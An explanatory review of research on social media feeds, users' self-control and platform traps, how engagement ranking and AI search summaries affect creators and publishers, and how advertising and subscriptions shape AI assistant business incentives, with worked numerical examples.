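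One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose the singer's music keeps this person listening for 30 minutes at a time, and calm music for 15. To make calm music the better choice for the algorithm, the listener has to refuse the singer more than half the time.

Each refusal means giving up something enjoyable. If the singer is worth 8 to the listener and calm music is worth 10, refusing loses 8 now and gains 2 on every later recommendation. Four later recommendations make up the loss, so refusing is worthwhile only for someone who plans more than five recommendations ahead, counting the one they refuse. If the singer is worth 9.5, the listener has to plan more than 20 ahead. Listeners who don't look that far ahead accept the singer every time, and the algorithm keeps recommending the singer.

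These figures apply when the algorithm recommends the tempting item by default because enough other users prefer it. How hard it is for one person to steer a feed therefore depends partly on what other people like.

A button for showing disinterest makes steering easier, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. If pressing it lowers the listener's payoff by 1, the listener needs to plan only 3.5 recommendations ahead instead of 5 in the first case, and 12.5 instead of 20 in the second. The listener can press the button and still play the singer almost half of the time, which lowers the payoff less than refusing outright.

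Shirali assumes that people know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has a perfect model of their behavior. Both assumptions probably make steering look easier than it is.

### Setting limits

Asking people to spend less time on feeds seems to achieve little. Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, reports on four experiments with more than 870 young adults. Researchers asked some of them to limit their social media use to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Their mental health did not improve, and the vast majority exceeded their limits. Because so few people kept to the limits, the experiments are weaker evidence about the effects of doing so.

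The average may also hide benefits for some people. Psychiatric News' *Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (2026) describes a study of frequent users with symptoms such as depression or anxiety, who may benefit from using their phones less.

An experiment from 2020 is still the most detailed test of whether people use social media more than they want to. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their phones that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They separately tested a temporary payment for using these apps less and a tool for setting daily limits.

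The experiment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, the paid group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three weeks for 12 minutes less. This suggests that social media use is partly a habit, in which using an app today makes people want to use it more tomorrow.

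The participants knew this but hardly acted on it. They learned about the payment three weeks before it began and could have made it easier to earn by cutting down early. Their response was at most about 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for people who take full account of their habits.

The second treatment gave people a tool for setting a daily limit on each app. When they reached a limit, the tool blocked the app, and in most cases they could not immediately override the block. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

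The limits worked better than the instructions in the newer experiments, perhaps because people chose the limits themselves and the tool enforced them. The surveys also guided participants through setting limits that matched their ideal use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song expect that the tool would have had a smaller effect without this help.

Using a model fitted to both treatments, they estimate that people would spend 48 fewer minutes a day on social media, a 31% reduction, if they had no self-control problems. This is more than the 22 minutes the limits saved because using the apps less also weakens the habit over time. In a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report large differences between people, with self-control problems adding less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

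The experiment also gives some idea of how well people foresee their own behaviour, which affects whether competition makes feeds better or worse. The control group underestimated its future use by an average of 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4%. That is small next to 48 minutes, so people seem to foresee most of their excess use. But a few people may be badly wrong even when the average error is small, and someone may predict their screen time correctly without knowing how it will make them feel.

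The 31% figure is uncertain. The experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, before short videos took up so much of people's time. The participants had answered ads on Facebook and Instagram and were not typical of American adults, though adjusting for this makes the estimate larger. The calculation also leaves out any effect that one person's use has on another's.

### Unwanted time and its cost

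Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems cost the average user $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across all American users. These problems account for almost 17 hours of use in that time, so each unwanted hour costs the user only about 28 cents.

People can waste a lot of time on a platform and still gain a great deal from it. In the example with 14 videos, four (29%) were unwanted. These reduced the net benefit by four-fifths, from 50 cents to 10, because each wanted video was worth only slightly more than the time it took. If each wanted video were worth 30 cents, the same four would reduce the net benefit by only a fifth, from $2.00 to $1.60.

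The payments people demand for leaving a platform suggest that the benefits are large. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025) asked 19,923 American users of four platforms how much they would need to be paid to give one up for a month. To encourage truthful answers, the researchers paid a randomly chosen few according to what they said. The averages were $101 for Facebook, $91 for Instagram, $87 for LinkedIn and $78 for X. Across all American users, that comes to between $53 billion and $215 billion a year for each platform.

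Aral and colleagues also found that people who spend more time on a platform tend to value it more. Time spent is therefore some evidence of which people value a platform more. But someone who gets a lot from a platform may also stay on it too long, so the finding doesn't show that any given person wants the last hour they spend there.

### Leaving for six weeks

The largest experiment found that people feel slightly better after leaving these platforms, which may seem surprising if they value them so highly. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) studied people who gave up one of the two platforms for the six weeks before the 2020 US election.

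The main samples contained 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay away for six weeks. They offered the others $25 to stay away for the first week only, so that everyone would see themselves as part of a study about leaving. Afterwards, the researchers asked how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks, and combined the answers into an index.

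The index improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and 0.041 for people who left Instagram. The Facebook improvement would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. According to Allcott and colleagues, the average psychological intervention improves emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations, so leaving Facebook had slightly more than a fifth of that effect.

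The Facebook result is unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is less certain because it is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the many other outcomes in the study. Facebook's effect seemed to come mainly from people over 35, and Instagram's from women under 25, but the researchers had not planned these comparisons.

People who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it that way. The study therefore mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with other apps and provides little evidence about life with less screen time. The same caution applies to studies of other technologies, such as *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which people gave up AI assistants for two weeks.

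The participants were also people willing to leave for $25 a week, or a little over $100 a month. That is close to the average payment Facebook users asked for in Aral and colleagues' study, but the sample excludes the people who value the platform most.

Several explanations could reconcile the high payments with the slight improvement in mood. People may value things that three questions about feelings don't measure, such as hearing about a friend's wedding or finding a job. They may also overestimate how much they will miss a platform. Or they may dislike the platform but be worse off if they alone leave it.

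### Products that users wish did not exist

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested the last of these explanations by making real-money offers to American college students. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results for more than 1,000 students.

TikTok users were willing to pay an average of $55 to keep their access for four weeks. When fewer other students on campus used TikTok, this fell to $39. The researchers then asked how much users would need to be paid to have TikTok switched off for everyone on campus, themselves included. On average, the users were instead willing to pay $24 to have this happen. Compared with their current situation, the average user's answers imply:

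| What happens for four weeks | Change for the user |
|---|---|
| Everyone keeps TikTok | 0 |
| Only this user loses it | −$55 |
| Everyone on campus loses it | +$24 |

Losing TikTok while others keep it is $79 worse than losing it together with everyone else. Each student has good reason to stay on TikTok, even though the average user would prefer that nobody had it. When asked why they used a product they wished would disappear, students most often cited fear of missing out. Others mentioned entertainment, information and addiction. The results for Instagram were similar.

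Payments for leaving a platform while everyone else stays, like those that Aral and colleagues measured, compare the first two rows of the table. They show that, in that case, people are better off on the platform than off it. To find out whether the platform's existence makes people better off, we need to compare the first row with the third. Bursztyn and colleagues find that the benefit is positive by the usual measure but negative once they include the harm to people who don't use the platform.

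The same problem affects Allcott and colleagues' experiment, in which people left while most of their friends stayed. If their friends had left with them, their mood might have improved more.

A trap also lets a firm gain users without improving its service, by making things worse for people who don't use it. For instance, a platform could stop people without accounts from seeing what their friends post. More people would then join, and they would value their accounts more highly, even though the change had made none of them better off.

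It is unclear how far the result extends beyond college campuses. Students see each other every day and are probably more afraid of missing out than most adults. A campus-wide shutdown is also harder to imagine than losing one's own account, so the $24 figure may be less reliable than the $55 figure. Some students may have used the question to express disapproval of TikTok.

### What people see and what they say they want

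People who want to spend an hour on a feed may still not want the posts it shows them in that hour. Experiments that change how a feed orders its posts can help to distinguish whether people object to the time they spend or to what they see.

In the newest of these experiments, researchers led by William Brady built three feeds for the social network Bluesky and randomly assigned 2,000 American users to them for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed favoured posts that people were likely to engage with, and another showed the newest posts first. The third demoted very frequent posters and toxic posts, and promoted posts that might lead to constructive discussion. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes the results.

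The engagement feed showed people about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election, and almost 80% more after it. Users of the engagement feed also came to see their own network as more hostile to the other party. After the election, users of the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

The engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. A platform that looked only at these figures would have seen little difference between a feed people enjoyed and one they enjoyed less. The researchers caution that Bluesky's users lean left and that two months is a short time.

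*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-week experiment from 2023 that randomly assigned active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one did increase engagement, and it also moved people's political opinions in a conservative direction. X's algorithm may have been better at holding attention than the one researchers built for Bluesky.

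Toxic posts may be part of why such algorithms work. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes a study that used a browser extension to estimate how rude, disrespectful or hostile posts affect engagement and welfare. If such posts increase engagement, ranking by engagement will favour them, whether or not people are glad to have seen them.

Earlier work on Twitter suggested that people often don't want what feeds choose for them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose with those that users would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm showed more emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these tweets made them feel worse. Users did not prefer the political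 tweets that the algorithm chose.

These findings support ranking posts partly by what people say they want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed news feeds for imaginary people with particular values. The paper concluded that ranking by stated preferences could improve feeds and make users more satisfied. But the task also shows the weakness of stated preferences, because the participants never had to read the news they chose.

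When people say what they want, they may be describing the person they would like to be. Someone might ask for long articles about foreign policy and then skip every one, so a feed based strictly on that request would serve them badly. Facebook users likewise said they wanted more posts from friends, but seeing more of them hardly changed how long they stayed.

A model with two selves can't show whether people want to spend the time they do on feeds, because it is based on the assumption that the reflective self is right. Someone who planned to go to bed at ten but stayed up laughing at videos with a friend may have been right to stay up.

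The voluntary limits in the 2020 experiment are harder to dismiss as wishful thinking. People could have set none, and they kept their limits for weeks after experiencing them. But the limits applied to whole apps, so they show how much time people wanted to spend on each app, not which posts they would rather have seen.

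## Do feeds and AI answers leave creators enough reason to make good material?

Feeds give creators a reason to make good material, but they also reward tricks that can cancel out the benefit to users. AI answers can weaken that reason, because they use creators' work without sending them readers. There is good evidence that AI answers reduce visits to websites, but much less evidence on whether creators respond by cutting their output.

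### Quality and tricks

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete to have a platform recommend their posts. Each creator decides how much effort to put into quality, such as checking facts, and how much to put into tricks, such as a sensational headline. Both increase engagement, but users like quality and dislike tricks. The platform recommends the most engaging post that is still worth the user's time. In a simple version,

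user's net benefit = baseline + quality − tricks

engagement = quality + tricks

creator's cost = quality + γ × tricks

where the baseline is what an effortless post is worth to the user. Tricks are cheaper than quality, so γ is less than 1. A creator earns 1 if the platform recommends their post.

Suppose users will accept at most one unit of tricks in a post made without effort. A creator who adds more tricks must add an equal amount of quality to keep users from rejecting the post, so the posts with the most tricks are also the best made. Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality and tricks rise together in this way if adding tricks takes effort or money and all users tolerate tricks equally. If tolerance varies, the pattern holds among posts aimed at the same kind of user, but not necessarily across the whole feed.

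They also looked for the pattern in Milli and colleagues' Twitter survey, using the author's anger as a measure of tricks and likes as a measure of quality. Angrier tweets got slightly more likes, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in the algorithmic feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support, because anger may attract likes even when the tweet is no better.

With two creators and a baseline of 1, the model's equations give:

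| How the platform chooses posts | Cost of a unit of tricks (γ) | Average quality of the recommended post | User's average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| By engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| At random | Any | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | Any | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Choosing posts at random is better for users here than ranking them by engagement, because it gives creators no reason to add tricks. But it also gives them no reason to add quality, so users get only the value of a post made without effort. If that value is zero, users gain nothing under either rule. When users differ in how well they tolerate tricks, ranking by engagement can be better or worse for them than random choice.

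The first two rows show that quality can fall when tricks take more effort, because creators have to spend more of their effort on them. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms publish their ranking formulas, so that creators don't waste effort working out how to game them. In this example, publishing the formula would raise quality but leave users slightly worse off, because the extra quality would only make up for extra tricks.

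Ranking by quality is best for users, but platforms cannot observe quality directly. Immorlica and colleagues suggest estimating it from user feedback, which could even increase engagement. If an audience has many groups that differ widely in their tolerance for tricks, creators who compete on engagement each aim at one group. Each creator can then expect only a few readers, so invests little in quality.

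### When good material disappears

Users in that model can judge a post without effort. In *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity*, Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026) study what happens when finding good material takes work. Each creator makes one item per period, and good items cost more to make than poor ones but earn the same per view. Users have time for only a fixed share of the items. Selective users put effort into searching and choose good items first, while passive users choose at random. Creators and users both gradually switch to whichever strategy leaves them better off.

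Suppose there are 20 items and people have time for ten. If exactly ten items are good, a selective person sees all ten and a passive person sees about five. Being selective is most valuable at this point, because with fewer good items there is less to find, and with more of them a passive person does almost as well. Good material can therefore last only if

items × share seen × (1 − share seen) × extra value of a good item > search cost

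If a good item is worth $1 more than a poor one, a person gains at most $5 by being selective. If searching costs $10, nobody stays selective, and good material disappears no matter how much there was at first. If a good item is worth $3 more and searching costs $2, a person can gain up to $15 by being selective, so good material can survive.

How much survives depends on what it costs to make and how much a view pays. With 100 people in the audience, the model's equations give these lasting outcomes:

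| Cost of a good item | Pay per view | Share of items that are good | Share of people who are selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $1.00 | 93% | 4% |
| $80 | $1.00 | 63% | 100% |
| $2 | $0.60 | 93% | 6% |
| $80 | $0.60 | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, a few selective people bring each good item two extra views, which is enough to cover its $2 cost. An $80 item covers its cost only if the whole audience is selective. When pay falls by 40%, even an item that everyone watches earns only $60, so nobody can afford to make the $80 item. Lower pay hardly affects cheap material but eliminates expensive material, which might include investigative reporting or product testing.

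Good material can also disappear when these conditions are met. If the whole audience is passive, careful work earns a creator no extra views. Chujyo and colleagues find that a market like the one in the first row usually recovers from a bad start, but one like that in the second row often doesn't. Even with a fully selective audience, the second market recovers only if more than 37.5% of its items are good at the start.

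Chujyo and colleagues suggest that generative AI could bring platforms closer to collapse by flooding them with material and making good items harder to find. In their model, good material becomes impossible to sustain only if the search cost exceeds the most a selective person can gain. Adding items without making them harder to search raises that maximum gain. If the number of items doubles from 20 to 40 and people still have time for ten, it rises from $15 to $22.50.

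An AI system that reads many pages and picks out the best information could also make searching almost effortless. In the model, this would help good creators if people then viewed their work. But an AI summary can give people the information without them ever viewing the work it came from.

### How many visits AI summaries take away

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that usually appear above the links in search results. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested their effect on 1,065 American adults who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. For two weeks in January and February 2026, a browser extension that participants installed hid the summaries from a random 374 people, moving the other results up to fill the gap, and left Google unchanged for another 396. Over 95% of these two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

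Radsch (2026), the paper's discussant, gives its revised figures in *No Cure Without Evidence?*. Google produced a summary for about 41% of searches. On those searches, the summary reduced clicks to outside websites by about 40%, from 0.62 to 0.37 per search. The share of searches that led to no website visit rose from 54% to 73%. Links inside the summaries accounted for only about 7% of the remaining clicks.

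Hiding the summaries did not change clicks on searches that would not have had one, which is strong evidence that the summaries caused the fall in clicks. Only summaries at the top of the page reduced clicks. In the first version of the paper, people who saw summaries clicked 19% less on average across all searches, with or without a summary.

Agarwal and Sen also sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query. These people visited even fewer websites and were less satisfied, but many dropped out, and some of their searches were probably better suited to a list of links.

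Data from ordinary browsing also link summaries to fewer clicks. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked 900 American adults in March 2025. Participants clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary only 1% of the time. Some of the difference could be due to the kinds of question that produce summaries, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the length and wording of the query.

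The effect on a single site can be much smaller. Google introduced AI summaries in the United States in May 2024 but not in the European Union until 2025. Because of this gap, *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares search visits to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and in French. English visits fell by 5.5% relative to German and 4.8% relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month.

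Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States. If the summaries affected only them, their search visits would have fallen by about 13%. The estimate also depends on the comparison language. Using Japanese gives a 16.5% fall, but over a shorter period and with a less similar audience. Google disputes the study's measure of search visits (Southern, 2026, *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*).

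Publishers report larger losses. The media company Ziff Davis said its visits from Google's unpaid results had fallen by about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). Figures like this also reflect other changes over the period, such as changes in Google's rankings and readers' interests, so they can't show how much of the loss the summaries caused.

Google's head of search, Reid (2025), responded to such reports in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, saying that total clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year and that people were searching more. 9to5Google's *Google says AI not causing traffic declines* noted that the company gave no specific internal figures.

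Total clicks could have stayed stable despite the experiment's 19% fall in clicks per search if the number of searches had grown by about 23%. Agarwal and Sen found no significant difference in how much people searched, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase. Their data don't support Google's claim that the remaining clicks are more valuable, because people who clicked through stayed on websites just as long, and left immediately just as often, whether or not they had seen summaries.

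### Using sources without paying for them

A company that answers questions with AI benefits from sources it doesn't pay for, which economists call free riding. Suppose a website spends $1,000 testing which boiler valves fail, 50,000 people look up the result, and each visit earns three cents. The site takes in $1,500. If AI summaries reduce visits by 40%, it takes in $900, which is $100 less than the test cost, so it has no financial reason to run the next one. If that next result would be worth 20 cents to each of 50,000 people, users lose $10,000 of value.

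An AI company could keep the tests going by paying the site $100. But if several companies use the results, each would rather let another pay. A company also has little reason to pay a site for information it can find elsewhere. Both problems remain no matter how the company earns money from its answers.

Some sites say losing visits has seriously damaged them. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), the music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for losing 70% of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell by 90%. These are individual cases, and sites that did well have less reason to speak out.

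Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite studies that found fewer questions and less participation on the programming forum Stack Overflow after ChatGPT launched. This may be because people took their questions to ChatGPT, not because experts lost interest in answering. They also cite a study in which Reddit communities received more comments after exposure to Google's AI Overviews. Reddit is one of the sources these summaries cite most often, so it may gain visitors that other sites lose.

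### The value of the time users save

The loss to websites has to be weighed against the time that summaries save readers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a site with ads earns about $9 to $31 per thousand page views, or one to three cents a visit. For someone whose time is worth $12 an hour, that equals three to nine seconds. A correct summary that saves ten seconds is therefore worth more to that reader than the visit would have been to the site. But this comparison counts only the immediate gain. As the boiler example shows, a small loss of revenue can end the supply of something worth far more.

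In Agarwal and Sen's survey, people who saw summaries were no more satisfied with Google than people who didn't, and they found information no easier to get. Radsch concludes that users gain nothing measurable. That is true of the survey results, but the survey could easily miss a small gain. Hiding the summaries led to about 7.6 more website visits per person over two weeks. If each visit took a minute, people without summaries lost only about half a minute a day, which they might not notice when rating Google as a whole.

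A better test would measure whether people got their answers. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes such a measure, developed at Microsoft. It allows for "good abandonment", where someone leaves without clicking because the results page has already answered the question. In 12 experiments, it agreed with Bing's older measure, sessions per user, in seven and disagreed in one; the other four were inconclusive. Using this measure to compare searches with and without summaries would be better evidence of the summaries' value than a satisfaction survey.

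### Paying for source material

Licensing deals, in which AI companies pay publishers to use their work, could replace some of the lost income. Google has begun licensing pilots and payment tests, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

Replacing lost ad revenue may take little money for a company of Google's size. Wikipedia has no ads, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate that a site with ads would lose $11 million to $37 million a year if its visits fell by as many as Wikipedia's did. Even the higher figure is less than 0.04% of the $102.9 billion that search advertising brought in across the United States in 2024.

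Most publishers are in a weak position to demand payment. Radsch argues that leaving Google's search index is not a realistic option for them. Google lets sites opt out of its AI features, but it can still summarise other sites and place the summary above the links, so opting out may not bring lost visits back. A site that opts out can also lose some of the visits it still gets. One site estimated that AI features had been sending it 21% of its Google clicks before it opted out, though clicks on its ordinary listings may have increased afterwards (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*).

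Agarwal and Sen expect large publishers to negotiate better deals than small ones, which could concentrate money and visibility among already powerful publishers. They add that payments do not replace the subscribers and regular readers a site gains from visits, and could leave the site dependent on Google. But if many good publishers refused to license their work, the answers could get worse.

The form of payment also affects publishers' incentives. A fixed annual fee keeps a publisher in business but gives it little reason to improve the next article. A fee per citation rewards useful work, but it also rewards tricks that make an AI system more likely to cite a page, much as ranking by engagement rewards sensational headlines.

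Money may not help much when creators are motivated by having an audience. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research suggesting that Wikipedia's volunteers have more reason to write and maintain articles when more people read them. Paying the foundation that runs Wikipedia would not bring back readers those volunteers had lost.

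## How do advertising and subscriptions change what an AI assistant is built to do?

Advertising gives an AI company a reason to produce more replies that can carry ads. A flat subscription gives it a reason to keep subscribers while spending little on answering them. Neither pays the company for the full value of a good answer. Assistants also differ from feeds in what they cost to run, because each reply takes computation and a longer conversation therefore costs the company more.

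### Every reply costs money

A feed can show a stored video to one more person for almost nothing, but an AI assistant has to compute each reply. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that a chatbot query cost up to ten times as much as a standard search. The price of a given level of model ability has since fallen, but a firm can still spend more on a reply by using a larger model or letting it reason for longer.

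Suppose a reply costs one cent to compute, and the boiler owner can learn which valve to open from one reply or from five. After paying for computation, the firm earns:

| How the firm charges | Answer in one reply | Answer spread over five replies |
|---|---|---|
| Ads worth 1.6 cents a reply | 0.6 cents | 3 cents |
| Flat subscription (fee not counted) | −1 cent | −5 cents |
| 3 cents per reply | 2 cents | 10 cents |
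| 6 cents per answered question | 5 cents | 1 cent |

The firm that sells ads gains from the longer conversation only because each reply brings in more ad revenue than it costs to produce. If ads brought in 0.8 cents a reply, the firm would lose 0.2 cents on the short conversation and 1 cent on the long one. Cheaper computation therefore gives the firm more reason to prolong conversations. Charging per answered question works only if someone can judge whether an answer resolved the question.

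### How a flat fee can lead to worse answers

A flat fee gives a firm no reason to waste its subscribers' time, but it may not give the firm enough reason to answer them well. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and asks 200 questions. Each answer costs the firm 1 cent with a small model and 4 cents with a better one, so the firm keeps $18 with the small model and $12 with the better one. If each better answer is worth 5 cents more to the subscriber, the better model creates $10 of value for $6 of extra computation.

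The firm cares about how long subscribers stay. If 6% of them cancel each month with the small model, the average subscriber earns the firm $300 before leaving. The better model earns as much only if cancellations fall to 4%, and they may not fall that far if people can't tell a good answer from a merely plausible one. The firm could raise its price to $26 instead, but someone who asks only 20 questions a month gains $1 from the better model and might cancel.

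A firm can also save on computation by shortening replies or limiting the number of messages. Some of these limits prevent waste, because subscribers pay nothing extra for another question and may ask for things that are worth less to them than the computation costs the firm.

In *Monetizing Intelligence*, Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) identify a reason for poor service that applies even when users judge quality perfectly. In their model, a single firm offers plans that differ in quality, which includes the AI model, the amount of reasoning and the number of messages a user gets. Some users value quality more than others, but the firm can't tell which, so it has to let them choose a plan.

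To put the model in dollars, suppose users value the best service at anywhere from nothing to $40 a month, with all values equally common. Providing it costs the firm $20 per user, and providing half the quality costs a quarter as much. A user who values the best service at $20 would value a half-quality plan at $10, and it would cost $5 to provide. But a firm that earns money only from subscriptions offers no useful service to this user or to anyone who values the best service less. A cheap plan would tempt people who pay up to $30 for the best one, and the firm would have to cut its other prices to keep them.

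### When an ad is worth showing

A free reply without ads brings in nothing today, but it may help to persuade someone to subscribe later. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model a firm that decides whether to include an ad each time a free user asks a question. The user either reads the reply or turns to something else, such as a rival assistant. People who read enough ad-free replies subscribe, while reading replies with ads makes people more likely to leave for good. The firm does best to show an ad when

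value of the ad × chance that the user reads the reply ≥ long-run gain from leaving the ad out

The cost of computing the current reply drops out of this comparison because the firm pays it either way.

Suppose an ad earns a firm 2 cents if the user sees it, and the user has an 80% chance of seeing it, so it brings in 1.6 cents on average. An ad-free reply adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance that the user buys a subscription worth $60 to the firm, which brings in 3 cents on average. The firm therefore does better without the ad. To match the ad-free reply, the ad would have to earn at least 3.75 cents when seen, or slightly more if ads also drive users away.

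Whether the firm should show an ad depends on the question and the user. A person looking for a hotel might see an ad worth 20 cents, which brings in 16 cents on average, so the firm shows it. Zhang and colleagues find that the firm shows fewer ads to people who strongly dislike them and on questions where a reply without ads makes a particularly good impression.

Computing costs affect whether the firm shows an ad because they change how much a subscriber is worth. If the $60 subscriber needs another $30 worth of computation, the ad-free reply brings in only 1.5 cents, and the firm shows the ad. If a free user is expensive to serve and close to subscribing, the firm has more reason to leave out the ad, because it saves money by moving that user to a paid plan.

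Zhang and colleagues also simulated 500 users over 20 periods. Always showing ads brought in money early but lost users and slowed subscriptions. Never showing ads kept the most users but had the largest short-term cost. A firm that followed the rule above did at least as well as either. Switching to ad-free replies later didn't make up for having started with ads.

These results come from assumed numbers rather than data on real users. Zhang and colleagues report that total profit can be higher when ads are less profitable, because the firm then invests more in winning subscribers. That looks wrong for a firm that follows the best policy, because if its ads became more profitable, it could keep its old policy and earn at least as much as before. The pattern makes sense only for a firm that gives too much weight to immediate revenue.

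The main version of the model assumes that seeing ads makes people more willing to subscribe, while an extension assumes the opposite. If people do pay to escape ads, a firm has a reason to show more ads, and more annoying ones, than the 1.6 cents implies.

### Why rivals might reduce the number of ads

In Zhang and colleagues' model, a firm shows fewer ads when its rivals improve, because people become less likely to read its replies. If the probability that someone reads a reply falls from 0.8 to 0.5, an ad worth 2 cents when read brings in an average of 1 cent instead of 1.6. If the ad-free reply still brings in 3 cents, an ad now has to be worth at least 6 cents when read for the firm to show it.

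However, an ad-free reply can make a good impression only on people who read it. If its benefit falls in the same proportion, from 3 cents to about 1.9, the ad again needs to be worth 3.75 cents, so competition makes no difference. Zhang and colleagues get their result by assuming that the long-run advantage of ad-free replies grows as rivals improve. That assumption is plausible if people with a good alternative are quicker to leave over ads, but the model doesn't derive it from rivals' behaviour.

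They also assume that rivals don't affect existing subscribers, who in reality can cancel. If a better rival also halved the value of a subscription to $30, the ad-free reply would bring in about 0.9 cents, less than the ad, so competition would lead to more ads. The model includes rivals only as a better outside option, so it can't be used to predict what happens when several assistant companies set their ads and prices in response to each other.

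### Ads that pay for some users and cost others

Zhang and colleagues hold the quality of replies fixed and ask when to add an ad. Ji and colleagues let the firm choose the quality, advertising and price of every plan together. They assume that ads make a service less useful, because sponsorship can distort advice and because wary users may rely on the assistant less or tell it less. They also assume that a better assistant earns more from ads, for example because it understands more precisely what someone wants to buy. In their main example,

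useful quality = quality × (1 − δ × ad load)

ad revenue = λ × quality × ad load + r × (ad load − ad load² / 2)

In this model, ad load ranges from 0 to 1. At an ad load of 1, ads reduce the service's usefulness by a share δ. The parameter λ measures how much quality adds to ad revenue, and r measures what ads earn regardless of quality.

One of their cases uses δ = 0.6, λ = 0.2 and r = 0.15. In the dollar version, the heaviest advertising earns $3 a month from someone who gets almost no useful service and $11 from someone who gets the best. The model's equations then give:

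| Monthly value of the best service to the user | Price, subscriptions only | Price, ads allowed | User's net benefit, subscriptions only | User's net benefit, ads allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | No useful service | No useful service | $0 | $0 |
| $20 | No useful service | $1.20 | $0 | $0.40 |
| $24 | $4.40 | $1.90 | $0.40 | $0.78 |
| $30 | $12.50 | $5.63 | $2.50 | $1.71 |
| $40 | $30.00 | $31.50 | $10.00 | $8.50 |

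With ads, a quarter of all users get some useful service instead of none. The firm has a reason to serve the $20 user well because better service brings in more ad revenue. If ad revenue didn't depend on quality, the firm would still show this user ads but would provide nothing useful.

The $30 user gets a plan with some ads, and its useful quality is about 24% of the best service's, down from 50%. The lower price doesn't make up for this. The $40 user sees no ads and gets the same service as before but pays $1.50 more. The option of moving to a cheaper plan had kept this user's price down, and that option is now worse.

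About 42% of users gain and a third lose, but the losses are larger, so the average net benefit falls from $1.67 a month to $1.38. Ji and colleagues prove that, within the range of cases they study, the firm's extra profit always exceeds any such loss to users. They don't count advertisers' gains or any harm to websites that lose visitors.

Four experiments by Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, with 1,063 participants, support the idea that a better cheap plan draws people away from expensive ones. When the researchers offered one plan with ads and full features, users of free services preferred to move up to it, but paying subscribers preferred to move down to it. Offering two plans with ads weakened subscribers' preference for moving down and still attracted free users. People may choose differently when they renew a real subscription than they did in these experiments.

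Comparing ad-funded assistants only with subscriptions probably exaggerates how much access depends on ads. Many people already use free assistants without ads. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, a firm offers these because a free user may subscribe later. Ji and colleagues rule this out because each user in their model chooses a plan only once.

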